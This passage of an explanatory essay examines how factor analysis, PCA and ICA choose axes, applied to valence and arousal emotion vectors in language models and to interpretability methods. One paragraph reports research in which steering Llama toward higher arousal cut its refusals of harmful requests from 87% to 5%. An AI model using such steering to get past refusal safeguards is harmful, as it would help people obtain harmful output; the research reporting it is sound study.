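where p is the prediction from the tests and e is the rest. If f has variance 1, then p has variance R² and e has variance 1 − R². The remainder e is uncorrelated with every test, because otherwise the tests could have predicted more. Now flip its sign to get a different variable:

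f′ = p − e.

It has the same variance as f and the same correlation with every test, so it has the same loadings and fits the model equally well. The correlation between the two versions is the variance of p minus the variance of e, which is R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1. This is the lowest correlation that two equally valid versions of the factor can have.

When R² is 0.5, the lowest correlation is 0. Two researchers could then agree on every loading and still have uncorrelated sets of scores, so the people who score highest in one set would be average, as a group, in the other. In the four-test example, R² for each of the two perpendicular abilities is 0.78, and the lowest correlation is 0.55. Revelle reports nearly the same figures, 0.78 and 0.56, for one factor in a simulation with 12 test items and two factors.

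Adding tests helps determine the factor scores, but not the rotation. In Revelle's simulations with two factors, R² rose from 0.70 with 8 items to 0.95 with 72, which raises the lowest possible correlation from 0.40 to 0.90. A thousand more tests with the same two factors would determine the scores almost perfectly for any chosen axes, but one could still rotate the axes by 45 degrees.

Preacher and MacCallum consider this harmless for most interpretation, since a researcher can study the loadings without calculating anyone's score. It matters much more if someone wants to say how much of an ability a particular person has.

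Principal components don't have this problem. Each one is a weighted sum of the test scores, so anyone can calculate it exactly. A linear probe's score on an activation vector is exact for the same reason. Swift could also have calculated an exact "compactness" score for each of the 63 boxes, but exactness only shows that a score is a function of the measurements.

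## Are valence and arousal the true axes of a model's emotion vectors?

Psychologists have disagreed about which axes to use to describe feelings. Two groups described the same feelings with axes rotated 45 degrees from each other, and both sets are still in use. Researchers who mapped emotions inside language models in 2026 faced the same problem when they had to decide which directions to name.

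### Two pairs of axes for human feelings

*A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) arranges words for feelings around a circle, which psychologists call a circumplex. The horizontal axis is valence, from displeasure to pleasure, and the vertical axis is arousal, from sleepiness to high activation. Excitement lies at 45 degrees, halfway between pleasure and arousal. Distress is at 135 degrees, depression at 225 and relaxation at 315.

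Russell mapped 28 words, such as "tense" and "serene", in several ways. In one experiment, 36 students sorted the words into eight categories and then placed the categories around a circle. In another, 34 students grouped words for similar feelings without being given a circle or axes. Ratings of pleasantness and arousal provided a third map. Each map accounted for 94–95% of the variance in the others, so the circle doesn't depend much on the method.

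The circle doesn't show where the axes belong, though. Russell's words spread out around the whole circle, so they give about as many near-zero loadings at one rotation as at any other, and Thurstone's simple-structure criterion gives no reason to prefer one. Russell noted that rotating the axes 45 degrees would give one axis from depression to excitement and another from contentment to distress. He considered this description and the one using valence and arousal complementary.

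In 1985 the psychologists David Watson and Auke Tellegen proposed a model with the turned axes. They called one Positive Affect, from sluggish to excited, and the other Negative Affect, from relaxed to distressed. The conversion is

positive affect = (valence + arousal)/√2,

negative affect = (arousal − valence)/√2.

A feeling at (0.6, 0.6) on Russell's axes is equally pleasant and aroused. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the same feeling at about (0.85, 0), which is pure positive affect.

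| Feeling | Valence, arousal | Positive affect, negative affect |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.85, 0 |
| Happy | 0.85, 0 | 0.6, −0.6 |
| Relaxed | 0.6, −0.6 | 0, −0.85 |
| Sad | −0.85, 0 | −0.6, 0.6 |
| Distressed | −0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0.85 |

The main argument for Russell's axes is that each measures one thing. If a treatment raises someone's positive affect, you can't tell from the score alone whether the person feels better or just livelier. The argument for the turned axes is partly about causes. *There is no happiness in positive affect* (LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams, 2024) quotes later work in which Watson and his coauthors trace the high ends of the two axes to two basic biological and behavioural systems of activation. On this view, feeling relaxed is just the absence of one kind of activation. If the two systems exist, the turned axes match the causes, but correlations between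 mood words alone can't show that they do.

Both sides came to agree that the two pairs of axes describe one space, in which happy and sad are opposites. But many psychologists still assume from the name that "positive affect" covers every pleasant feeling, although happiness is an equal mixture of high positive affect and low negative affect, as the table shows. So when they read that positive and negative affect are independent, they conclude that happiness and sadness are unrelated.

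To find out how common this mistake is, LaRowe and colleagues analysed 135 of 140 articles randomly sampled from 14 leading journals. They classed 57 as using the turned axes, and 30 of these (53%) contained the mistake. On a stricter count, which ignored feelings of neutral arousal such as happiness, 17 did. Some of the 57 articles' authors may have used a popular questionnaire based on the model without having any view about axes. But the mistake was more common in articles that cited Watson's work for their concept of affect (70%) than in the rest (37%). Watson and his coauthors had suggested the clearer names "positive activation" and "negative activation" in 1999, but none of the 135 articles used them.

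### How researchers extracted emotion vectors from Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used a five-step procedure to look for emotion concepts in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

1. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write stories about characters who felt each one. There were 12 stories on each of 100 topics, so 1,200 for every emotion.
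2. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual-stream activations for each emotion, starting from the 50th token of each story. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
3. They subtracted the average over all 171 emotions.
4. They collected activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the principal components that explained half of the variance there, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.
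5. They ran a principal component analysis on the 171 vectors that remained.

The first component explained 26% of the variance, with joy and contentment at one end and fear, sadness and anger at the other. The second explained 15% and separated words like "outraged" and "enthusiastic" from words like "nostalgic". Across the 45 words that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated 0.81 with rated pleasure, and the second correlated 0.66 with rated arousal.

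Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since they expect much simpler models of word meaning to show a similar structure. They treat it as a check that their vectors make sense. They also report that arousal occupies a mix of the second and third components, depending on the layer. This is probably because of how principal component analysis works.

### How principal component analysis chooses axes

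Suppose the emotion vectors have mean zero, and let C be their covariance matrix. The variance of the vectors along a unit direction u is uᵀCu. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. The second has the largest variance of all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.

In the plane of two components with variances a and b, the variance at an angle θ from the first is

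a cos²θ + b sin²θ.

If a and b are equal, the variance equals a at every angle. The rule then doesn't single out any pair of axes, so the software returns an arbitrary one. This happens with a perfect circumplex, such as eight feelings evenly spaced around a circle, because the variance is the same in every direction.

Adding a synonym of "excited" to the eight words makes the variance largest along the line from depression to excitement, so the analysis returns Watson and Tellegen's axes. Adding a synonym of "pleased" instead gives Russell's axes. The original eight feelings keep their positions in both cases, so the axes depend entirely on which feeling has an extra word, and a list of 171 English emotion words has many near-synonyms.

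Real emotion vectors vary more in some directions than in others, so the rule can usually pick out axes. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had no training as an assistant, using new stories again written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. At layer 31 of 46, the first three components explained 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. The first is well separated from the second, but the second and third are nearly equal.

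How much this matters can be calculated. If a change in the word list gives the vectors a covariance c between two old components, the new components lie at an angle φ to the old ones, where

tan 2φ = 2c/(a − b).

A correlation of only 0.08 between the second and third components would rotate them by 24 degrees, while the same correlation between the first and second would rotate those two by 6 degrees.

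Hollowell's tests with shorter word lists fit this pattern. When he refitted the analysis to random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three sets, and its median correlation with that component fell from 0.67 to 0.43. Arousal also moved off the second component when he refitted the analysis to the 45 words with human ratings. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because the result doesn't hold across word lists and layers.

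This judgement is fair to the second component but seems too harsh on arousal. At layer 26, the second component alone correlated 0.41 with human ratings of arousal, while the best weighted sum of the second and third reached 0.71. At layer 31, the figures were 0.67 and 0.75. The best weighted sum of two components always fits at least as well as one, but the gap at layer 26 is probably too large to be due to chance. The model's activations seem to contain information about arousal at both layers, and the analysis happens to split it between two axes at layer 26.

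One way around this is to fit the axes to ratings. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, extracted vectors for 27 emotions from Llama 3.1-8B. No single component correlated more than 0.54 with arousal. They then used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to fit a weighted sum of components to the ratings. This raised the correlation to 0.87 for arousal, and from 0.89 to 0.97 for valence. With only 27 emotions and several weights to choose, a good fit is easy. On 44,728 individual words, the fitted valence axis correlated 0.71 with human ratings and the arousal axis only 0.23. Sun and colleagues attribute the low arousal figure to the lack of context, since a single word gives little indication of how aroused anyone is.

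Regression can't choose between the two pairs of axes either. If Z holds the emotions' scores on the components and y their ratings, the fitted weights are

β = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀy,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. This is linear in y. So if we replace the valence ratings with ratings of positive activation, (valence + arousal)/√2, the new weights are the sum of the old valence and arousal weights, divided by √2. The method finds an axis for whichever pair of names the researcher starts with.

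### The other choices

Subtracting the mean removes everything the 171 sets of stories have in common. Much of this is presumably about English prose and storytelling, so there is good reason to remove it. But the subtraction would also remove anything that all emotions might share, such as a general difference between emotional and neutral text.

Russell did something similar with self-reports from 343 students. He adjusted the answers so that each person had the same mean and variance across 518 adjectives, because some people agree with almost any description of themselves. This removes any general factor on which all the words load equally. Neither analysis could have found a general factor of emotion comparable to Spearman's g, even if one exists.

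The mean also sets the zero point. In Gemma, 93 of the 171 emotions fall on the negative half of the valence axis, which Hollowell attributes to the word list rather than the model. A vector with zero valence is as pleasant as the average word on the list, so a list with more pleasant words would move zero toward the pleasant end.

Removing the neutral components appears to matter least. In Gemma, this step removed 18% of the variance, but skipping it lowered the correlation with human ratings only from 0.72 to 0.68 for valence and from 0.67 to 0.62 for arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings also hold without this step.

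The results of principal component analysis also depend on a less visible choice, the units in which each entry of the activation vector is measured. Changing these units is another invertible linear map. The analysis gives every entry equal weight, but the model may not. Gemma's final normalisation step multiplies some entries by as much as 82, so a direction with large variance before that step could have relatively small variance after it.

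### Different stories and different layers

The stories can also affect the axes. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested this with two open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote a set of stories about the 171 emotions, and the researchers extracted vectors from both models with both sets. They compared the first two components with human ratings at every layer. The table gives the highest correlation in each case.

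| Model | Author of the stories | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Valence appeared every time. The result for arousal depended on the source of the stories, and changing the model being analyzed made almost no difference. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of arousal, though they haven't checked this. That explanation would fit the method, because stories that differ little in arousal produce vectors that vary little in that direction.

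Each set had only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the original study, so noise may have lowered all the arousal figures. But noise can't easily explain the difference between the two sets, because they were the same size.

Russell found the same problem in people. In his self-report data, scales of pleasure and arousal correlated at 0.36, although the two were almost uncorrelated in ratings of the words themselves. One possible reason he gave was that students were more often delighted or bored than angry or tranquil. How often each feeling occurs affects the correlations, and therefore the components, without changing what the feelings are like.

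Even the valence result depends on the layer. In Gemma-4-E4B, with its own stories, the correlation between valence and the first component was 0.83 at layer 16 and 0.14 at layer 17. Yet the overall arrangement of the emotion vectors stayed fairly similar throughout the model, with every pair of layers scoring at least 0.73 on a scale where 1 means the same geometry. Some other difference between the vectors probably became larger than valence and so became the first component, but van der Ben and colleagues didn't look for valence beyond the second component.

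### What the agreement with human ratings supports

There is good evidence that emotion vectors share a low-dimensional structure with human ratings. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) drew a two-dimensional map of emotions at each layer of two other models and compared each map with one of human valence and arousal ratings. The maps matched better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

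There is also strong evidence that valence is the largest difference between emotions, despite the exceptions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) examined 21 combinations of a model and a source of stories or images. The median correlation between the first component and valence was 0.90. The correlation with valence exceeded 0.8 for at least one set of human ratings in 14 of the 21 combinations, while the correlation with arousal did so in four. However, these analyses used only six emotions, and high correlations are much more likely by chance with six points than with 45.

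Hollowell's data appear to support the stronger claim that the model uses Russell's axes. The first component correlates 0.72 with pleasure and −0.13 with arousal. The second correlates 0.67 with arousal and −0.02 with pleasure. Hollowell concludes that the two components are separate axes for valence and arousal, not a rotated blend.

But suppose we scale the two components to equal variance and turn them by 45 degrees, and do the same with the human ratings. If the two components are uncorrelated across the 45 words, and the two ratings are too, the correlations become

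(0.72 − 0.13 − 0.02 + 0.67)/2 = 0.62 for positive activation,

(0.72 + 0.13 + 0.02 + 0.67)/2 = 0.77 for negative activation.

The average is about 0.69 for both pairs of axes, so the turned components match the turned ratings as well, on average, as the original components match the original ratings. The low cross-correlations show that the directions of largest variance happen to lie close to valence and arousal, but not that the model treats those directions differently from others in the same plane.

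### What would favour one pair

One reason to treat valence and arousal as separate axes would be that the model computes them differently. Hollowell applied the same analysis to Gemma's input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before any layer has run. The first component correlated 0.48 with pleasure, but the second correlated only 0.18 with arousal. Valence may therefore come largely from the words, while the network computes arousal from context. If so, rotated axes would mix an early quantity with a late one. The evidence is weak for now, because the test looked for arousal only on the second component, which Hollowell found to be a poor guide to arousal in the early layers.

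Steering is another source of evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities and calculated a preference score for each activity. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. This suggests that the vectors affect the model's choices, but the effect of a given vector is the same whichever axes someone uses to describe it. (How much steering can prove about a direction's meaning is a separate question.)

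Sun and colleagues came closer to testing the axes themselves. They steered Llama in 12 directions within the valence–arousal plane, 30 degrees apart, and had another model score the resulting text for valence and arousal on scales from 1 to 5. Steering towards higher arousal raised arousal by 0.50 and barely changed valence, as expected if the two are separate. But steering towards positive valence raised valence by 0.75 and arousal by 0.49. On the turned axes, that change is +0.88 in positive activation and only −0.18 in negative activation. The direction meant to change only valence therefore produced something closer to excitement than to contentment. Sun and colleagues note that people also rate very pleasant and very unpleasant text as more arousing, so the asymmetry may come from language rather than from a badly placed axis.

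Sun and colleagues' experiments on refusal are more informative. Increasing arousal cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5% on one benchmark. As controls, they also steered in random directions, including some within the valence–arousal plane, and found little effect. This is odd, because most directions in the plane point partly along the arousal axis and should have part of its effect. If steering had little effect at every other angle in the plane, that would be evidence that arousal has a special role in the model.

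A fuller test would measure many behaviours at every angle and record where each responds most strongly. Peaks near 0 and 90 degrees would favour Russell's axes, and peaks near 45 and 135 degrees would favour Watson and Tellegen's. If the peaks were scattered around the circle, there would be little reason to prefer either pair.

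## When can data fix the axes?

Principal component analysis and ordinary factor analysis use only the variances of the measurements and the correlations between them, so neither can distinguish between two explanations that imply the same correlations. But data usually contain more information, and if the quantities behind the measurements are independent and don't follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), the shape of the cloud of data points can show where the axes belong.

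### Why Gaussian data leave the axes free

Suppose there are two unobserved quantities, s₁ and s₂, called sources. They are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. A researcher measures two weighted sums of them, x = As, without knowing the matrix A. The columns of A are the writing directions of the two sources.

The covariance matrix of the measurements is AAᵀ, which partly determines A. The researcher can use it to whiten the data, which means changing the coordinates so that the variance is 1 in every direction. The whitened data are a rotated copy of the sources, possibly with a reflection. In d dimensions, A has d² unknown entries and the covariance matrix puts d(d + 1)/2 constraints on them, which leaves the d(d − 1)/2 angles of the rotation unknown. There is one such angle in two dimensions, and there are 294,528 in the 768 dimensions of the activation vectors in GPT-2 Small,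 an early language model from OpenAI.

If the sources are Gaussian, no amount of data will reveal these angles. The probability density of a pair (s₁, s₂) is then proportional to

exp(−s₁²/2) × exp(−s₂²/2) = exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the centre. The cloud is round, so a rotated copy has exactly the same distribution. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, point to a theorem that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published in 1860: the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables for which this is true. With any other distribution, some rotations change the cloud.

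### How kurtosis reveals the axes

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of the variable's fourth power. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3.

Let both sources have excess kurtosis κ, and project the whitened data onto a direction at angle θ from the first source's axis. The projection is s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ. When we average its fourth power, every term with an odd power of a source disappears, because the sources are independent and have mean 0. This leaves

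(κ + 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ) + 6 cos²θ sin²θ.

Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the part that doesn't involve κ always adds up to 3. The excess kurtosis of the projection is therefore

κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

| Angle from a true axis | Heavy tails, κ = 3 | Gaussian, κ = 0 | Uniform, κ = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0 | −1.20 |
| 15° | 2.63 | 0 | −1.05 |
| 30° | 1.88 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 45° | 1.50 | 0 | −0.60 |

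With heavy-tailed sources, the excess kurtosis is 3 along the true axes and 1.5 midway between them, so a researcher can find the axes by rotating the candidate axes until the kurtosis peaks. With uniform sources, which have lighter tails than a Gaussian, the kurtosis is lowest along the true axes. In both cases, a mixture of the sources is closer to Gaussian than the sources are. With Gaussian sources, the kurtosis is the same in every direction, so it can't identify the axes.

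*Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han and Zhang, 2022) gives the formula for any number of sources. For a unit vector, the excess kurtosis is κ times the sum of the fourth powers of the entries. An equal blend of k sources therefore has an excess kurtosis of κ/k. With 768 sources and κ = 3, the excess kurtosis of a random direction averages about 0.01. So almost every direction in a large space can look Gaussian even if every source has heavy tails.

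### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods that usually whiten the data and then search for the rotation whose axes are least Gaussian. The theorem behind it comes from a 1994 paper by the French researcher Pierre Comon. It has three conditions:

- The measurements are a linear mixture x = As, and A is invertible, so there are as many measurements as sources.
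- The sources are independent of one another.
- At most one source is Gaussian.

The distribution of x then determines A, except for the order, sign and scale of its columns. The scale stays free because doubling a source and halving its column gives the same measurements. Researchers usually fix the scale by setting each source's variance to 1. If several sources are Gaussian, they can still rotate among themselves, but this doesn't affect the writing directions of the non-Gaussian ones.

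Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. If we rotate two independent, heavy-tailed sources with equal variance by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are still uncorrelated. But they aren't independent, because an extreme value in one source usually makes both new coordinates large. ICA uses this pattern, which correlations don't capture.

ICA also handles any invertible linear map applied to the activations. Whitening undoes the map up to a rotation, and ICA then finds the rotation. Two researchers who describe the same activations with different axes, even non-orthogonal ones, should therefore get the same component scores up to order and sign. Each component has separate reading and writing directions, given by a row of A⁻¹ and the corresponding column of A.

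### Varimax as statistical inference

Rohe and Zeng noticed that for whitened data, varimax maximises the sum of the fourth powers, which is the kurtosis search from the two-source example. They proved that varimax applied to the principal components recovers the true factors, except for order and sign, if the factors are independent of one another and each has a kurtosis above 3. Each factor's values must also be drawn independently for each person, from the same distribution.

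The criticism that rotation is arbitrary is correct if one has only a table of correlations, or if the factors are Gaussian. But if the factors are heavy-tailed and the individual scores are available, varimax can estimate the true axes. For uniform factors, which have light tails, varimax would choose axes at 45 degrees to the true ones, because kurtosis is highest there.

The result also gives Thurstone's search for zeros a statistical basis. Rohe and Zeng show that any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. For example, a variable that is 0 90% of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability has a kurtosis of 10. Thurstone told researchers to plot each pair of factors and look for "radial streaks" of points. He warned that no placement of the axes would be convincing if the points filled a circle evenly. In effect,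 he was checking for non-Gaussian factors by eye. Rohe and Zeng found such streaks in a table showing which words appear in each of 300,000 New York Times articles, and varimax lined the streaks up with the axes.

It's less clear that this helps in the dispute over intelligence. Scores on ability tests are often close to Gaussian, partly because test makers scale them that way, and most psychologists believe abilities correlate. One could instead treat the loadings as the heavy-tailed data, which is closer to what Thurstone did, but then each test counts as one data point, and there may be too few tests.

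Han and Zhang showed that, for k factors with a fixed kurtosis above 3, the number of data points varimax needs grows at least as fast as k². With fewer, varimax can overfit. A whitened data point in k dimensions typically lies about √k from the centre, so its coordinate on an axis that runs through it is also about √k. The fourth power of that coordinate is about k², which adds about k²/n to the axis's kurtosis, the average fourth power over all n points. When n is much smaller than k², such an axis has a higher kurtosis than any true factor. The theorem leaves out constants and assumes fairly well-behaved tails, so it doesn't give an exact minimum for a particular dataset.

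### Nonlinear mixing and what restores a solution

ICA's guarantee depends on linear mixing. When the mixing is nonlinear, nobody can recover the sources from observations alone without further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues cite Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello et al. (2019) for this result.

A method that allows any nonlinear mixing cannot distinguish the original sources from certain blends of them, even with unlimited data. To see why, we can start with two independent sources with any smooth distributions and stretch each one separately until it is a standard Gaussian. The joint distribution is now round, so rotating it by 45 degrees gives new coordinates that are again independent Gaussians. Undoing the stretching on each coordinate then gives two independent variables with the same distributions as the original sources, but each is a blend of both.

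How much this matters for language models depends on the claim. If the linear representation hypothesis is right and activations are sums of directions, linear ICA is a reasonable tool for finding those directions. A claim that the components match the factors that produced the text, such as the writer's mood, is harder to support because those factors are almost certainly mixed nonlinearly.

Joshi and colleagues list three kinds of further information that can make the problem solvable: interventions, natural variation between settings or over time, and restrictions on the sources or the mixing. Methods that use natural variation often need an auxiliary variable, such as a label for the time or place of each observation.

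Data from several settings can fix the axes even when the sources are Gaussian. Suppose two Gaussian sources are mixed in the same way in two collections of texts. Both have variance 1 in the first collection, but their variances are 4 and 1 in the second. After whitening, the first collection forms a round cloud. In the same coordinates, the second forms an ellipse whose long axis points along the first source. Coordinates along axes at 45 degrees to the true ones are uncorrelated in the first collection but have a correlation of 0.6 in the second. Only the true axes give uncorrelated coordinates in both, though their order and signs remain undetermined.

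The settings have to vary in the right way. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts, and provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them, just as no rotation could separate density from cost in Armstrong's metal boxes.

### How far training fixes the last layer

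Applying an invertible linear map to a language model's final activations, and a matching map to its unembedding vectors, leaves every word probability unchanged. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, if two models give the same probabilities for every input, their final activations differ only by a single invertible linear map.

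The proof is short. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of words i and j is

log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (γᵢ − γⱼ) · λ,

where λ is the final activation vector and γᵢ is the unembedding vector of word i. The normalising constant cancels. Two models with the same probabilities must agree on this number for every pair of words. If λ has M entries, choose M pairs of words and put the differences γᵢ − γⱼ into the columns of a matrix L for one model and L′ for the other. Then

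L′ᵀλ′ = Lᵀλ, and so λ′ = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀλ.

The matrix in front of λ doesn't depend on the text, so one linear map converts every activation.

The argument requires L and L′ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This condition requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 Small easily has enough, since its activation vectors have 768 entries and its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The argument also requires the scores to be dot products that a softmax function turns into probabilities. Many image classifiers and most language models have this form.

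The requirement of identical probabilities is harder to meet. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, cite a 2025 result by Nielsen and coauthors that two models can make close predictions, by the usual measure, and still have quite different final activations. The theorem also covers only the last layer. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were more linearly similar across models than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem but doesn't strictly test it, because the four models don't give identical probabilities.

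Nelson and colleagues extend the idea to earlier layers. If a model's outputs are fixed and its later layers roughly preserve small distances between activations, then the earlier activations are nearly fixed up to a rotation and a shift. The less the later layers stretch or squeeze distances, the smaller the error. ICA can then reduce the unknown rotation to a choice of the axes' order and signs. Nelson and colleagues admit that the condition on distances is hard to test.

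One experiment tested whether independent component analysis (ICA) makes separately trained models agree. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, matching individual coordinates left an average error of 0.219, on a scale where 1 is the full spread of the activations. The best rotation, found by comparing the two models directly, reduced the error to 0.150. ICA, fitted to each model separately, reduced it to 0.202, which is about 25% of the best rotation's improvement. That share was 59% and 38% for two pairs of masked-autoencoder image models, and 40% for a pair of image classifiers.

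A quarter is a modest result for the language model. The components may not be independent, or the ICA fit may be noisy. Agreement also wouldn't prove that the components are correct, since two models could consistently yield the same wrong ones. Nelson and colleagues call consistency between training runs "statistical identifiability" and recovery of the factors that produced the data "structural identifiability".

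Nelson and colleagues also tested the effect of rotation alone, using microscope images of cells. They whitened a model's activations, rotated them either with ICA or at random, and trained decision trees to detect which cells had an altered gene. Decision trees split on one coordinate at a time, so the choice of axes affects them. ICA did better than the random rotation for all six genes, by 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both versions contain the same information, so the gain has to come from the axes.

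### ICA Lens

In *ICA Lens* (June 2026), Liu and Han applied ICA to the language models GPT-2 Small, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collected one million activations from a public collection of texts, scaled each to length 1, whitened the results and searched for the least Gaussian axes.

Scaling every vector to the same length makes the search more stable, because a few very long activations would otherwise dominate it. With one million activations, the search met the strict stopping rule in 8 of GPT-2's 12 layers with this step and 2 without it. But the step also makes ICA's results depend partly on the choice of coordinates. A map that stretches the space would change the vectors' lengths and could therefore change the components. Rotations still make no difference, because they preserve lengths.

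The ICA components were less Gaussian than random directions, whose excess kurtosis stayed close to zero, and less Gaussian than the directions in public sparse autoencoders (SAEs). This is expected, because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The comparison with SAEs is also slightly unfair, since Liu and Han projected the activations onto ICA's reading directions but onto the SAEs' writing directions. The SAE directions were also clearly less Gaussian than random ones, which is more informative because nobody had trained the SAEs to find non-Gaussian directions.

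Overfitting probably doesn't explain the components. With 768 dimensions and one million activations, an axis through one typical data point would gain an excess kurtosis of only about 0.6. These four components from GPT-2 Small are far above that:

| Label given by Liu and Han | Excess kurtosis | Average context needed, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The word "after" | 298 | 1.0 |
| Scientific citation | 33 | 2.0 |
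| Gaming language | 31 | 3.2 |
| Repetition of an earlier section header | 23 | 7.7 |

The last column shows how much text, up to and including the current token, the model needs before the component becomes active. Components with higher kurtosis tend to need less context, with correlations of −0.41 to −0.50 in the three models. Kurtosis therefore favours words and short phrases. A concept like honesty, which depends on a longer stretch of text, may be harder for ICA to find.

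To check whether the components make sense to people, annotators examined 50 random components from each model. They labeled 142 of the 150, 127 of them with high confidence. A second annotator wrote new test sentences for the 127 and judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. For example, the gaming component scored 21.5 on advice about a video game and 0.2 on a similarly structured sentence about a dinner. These are good results, but the second annotator knew the original labels, and the audit doesn't show how often people would find a convincing label for a random direction.

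ICA and SAEs found partly the same directions. For each model, Liu and Han picked the audited ICA components with the lowest, median and highest similarity to their nearest SAE direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The medians were 0.42 to 0.44, an angle of about 65 degrees. The highest values were 0.68 to 0.75, and the lowest were 0.08 to 0.10. If the SAE directions were replaced by as many random ones, the nearest to a given component would have a cosine of roughly 0.1, so the median overlap is well above chance but far from a match. Two reasonable methods therefore give different lists of directions for the same layer. ICA can't return more components than the space has dimensions, so if the model represents more concepts than that, ICA would have to leave out or merge some.

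The most relevant benchmark for the choice of axes is sparse probing, where a classifier must recognise a concept from only a few components. ICA did consistently better than principal component analysis (PCA) and about as well as public SAEs. If ICA and PCA both keep every dimension, they describe the same space, and a linear probe using all the components could do equally well with either. ICA's advantage with only a few components suggests that its axes lie closer to the concepts people label.

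### Are statistically special axes the ones a model uses?

ICA's axes are based only on how activations vary, so they may not matter to the model's later computation.

Suppose one source is active when a text mentions a disease and another when it mentions a lawsuit. Both are rare and they are independent, so ICA finds them. But suppose later layers use only their sum, to make the next words more formal. The direction that affects the output then lies at 45 degrees to both components, and the difference between the sources has no effect. If each source has an excess kurtosis of 3, the sum has 1.5, the lowest value in the plane. ICA has correctly identified the sources that produced the activations, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which directions later layers use.

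If later layers depend on a quantity with a Gaussian distribution, ICA's objective doesn't favor giving it its own axis. And since rare words are heavy-tailed in ordinary text, ICA might well find word components even in a network with random weights, which hasn't learned to use them.

Joshi and colleagues describe evidence of such a gap between information and use in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A linear probe could identify parts of speech with more than 97% accuracy, but when other researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT's ability to predict words barely changed. These experiments used directions from probes rather than ICA, but the same problem could affect any direction found only by observing activations.

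Joshi and colleagues generalize this point using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Questions on the lowest rung are about association, such as whether a component tends to be active when the model refuses a request. Those on the next rung are about intervention, such as whether changing the component changes how often the model refuses. Those on the highest rung are about counterfactuals, such as whether the model would have refused a particular request if the component had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state which quantity they want to know, which interventions they have in mind, and which alternative explanations their evidence can't rule out.

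ICA's statistics belong on the lowest rung of evidence, even when its theorem applies perfectly. The theorem guarantees a unique answer about the distribution of activations, which is an advance over an arbitrary rotation, but it doesn't establish whether the model uses the directions ICA finds. Liu and Han did intervene on their components, removing the few most associated with a concept. This lowered the score of a probe for that concept more selectively than removing SAE features did, but the test measures the effect on probes, not on the text that the model writes.

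Joshi and colleagues argue that this can matter even when the axes are useful in practice, because success on one task is a reason to expect success on another only if it rules out explanations that would fail there. They also accept that some tasks need more certainty about the axes than others. A simple classifier works equally well after any invertible linear map, so it doesn't need fixed axes. Steering may need only the right subspace for a concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual directions.

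## Do a network's own coordinates have special meaning?

ICA has to search for its axes, but the entries of a network's activation vectors, as the computer stores them, already define a set of axes. It would be convenient if each entry had a meaning. How plausible this is depends on where the entry is in the network, because a transformer treats neuron outputs very differently from the coordinates of its residual stream.

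### Why neurons have special axes

Each transformer layer contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In its simplest form, the block computes

F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x).

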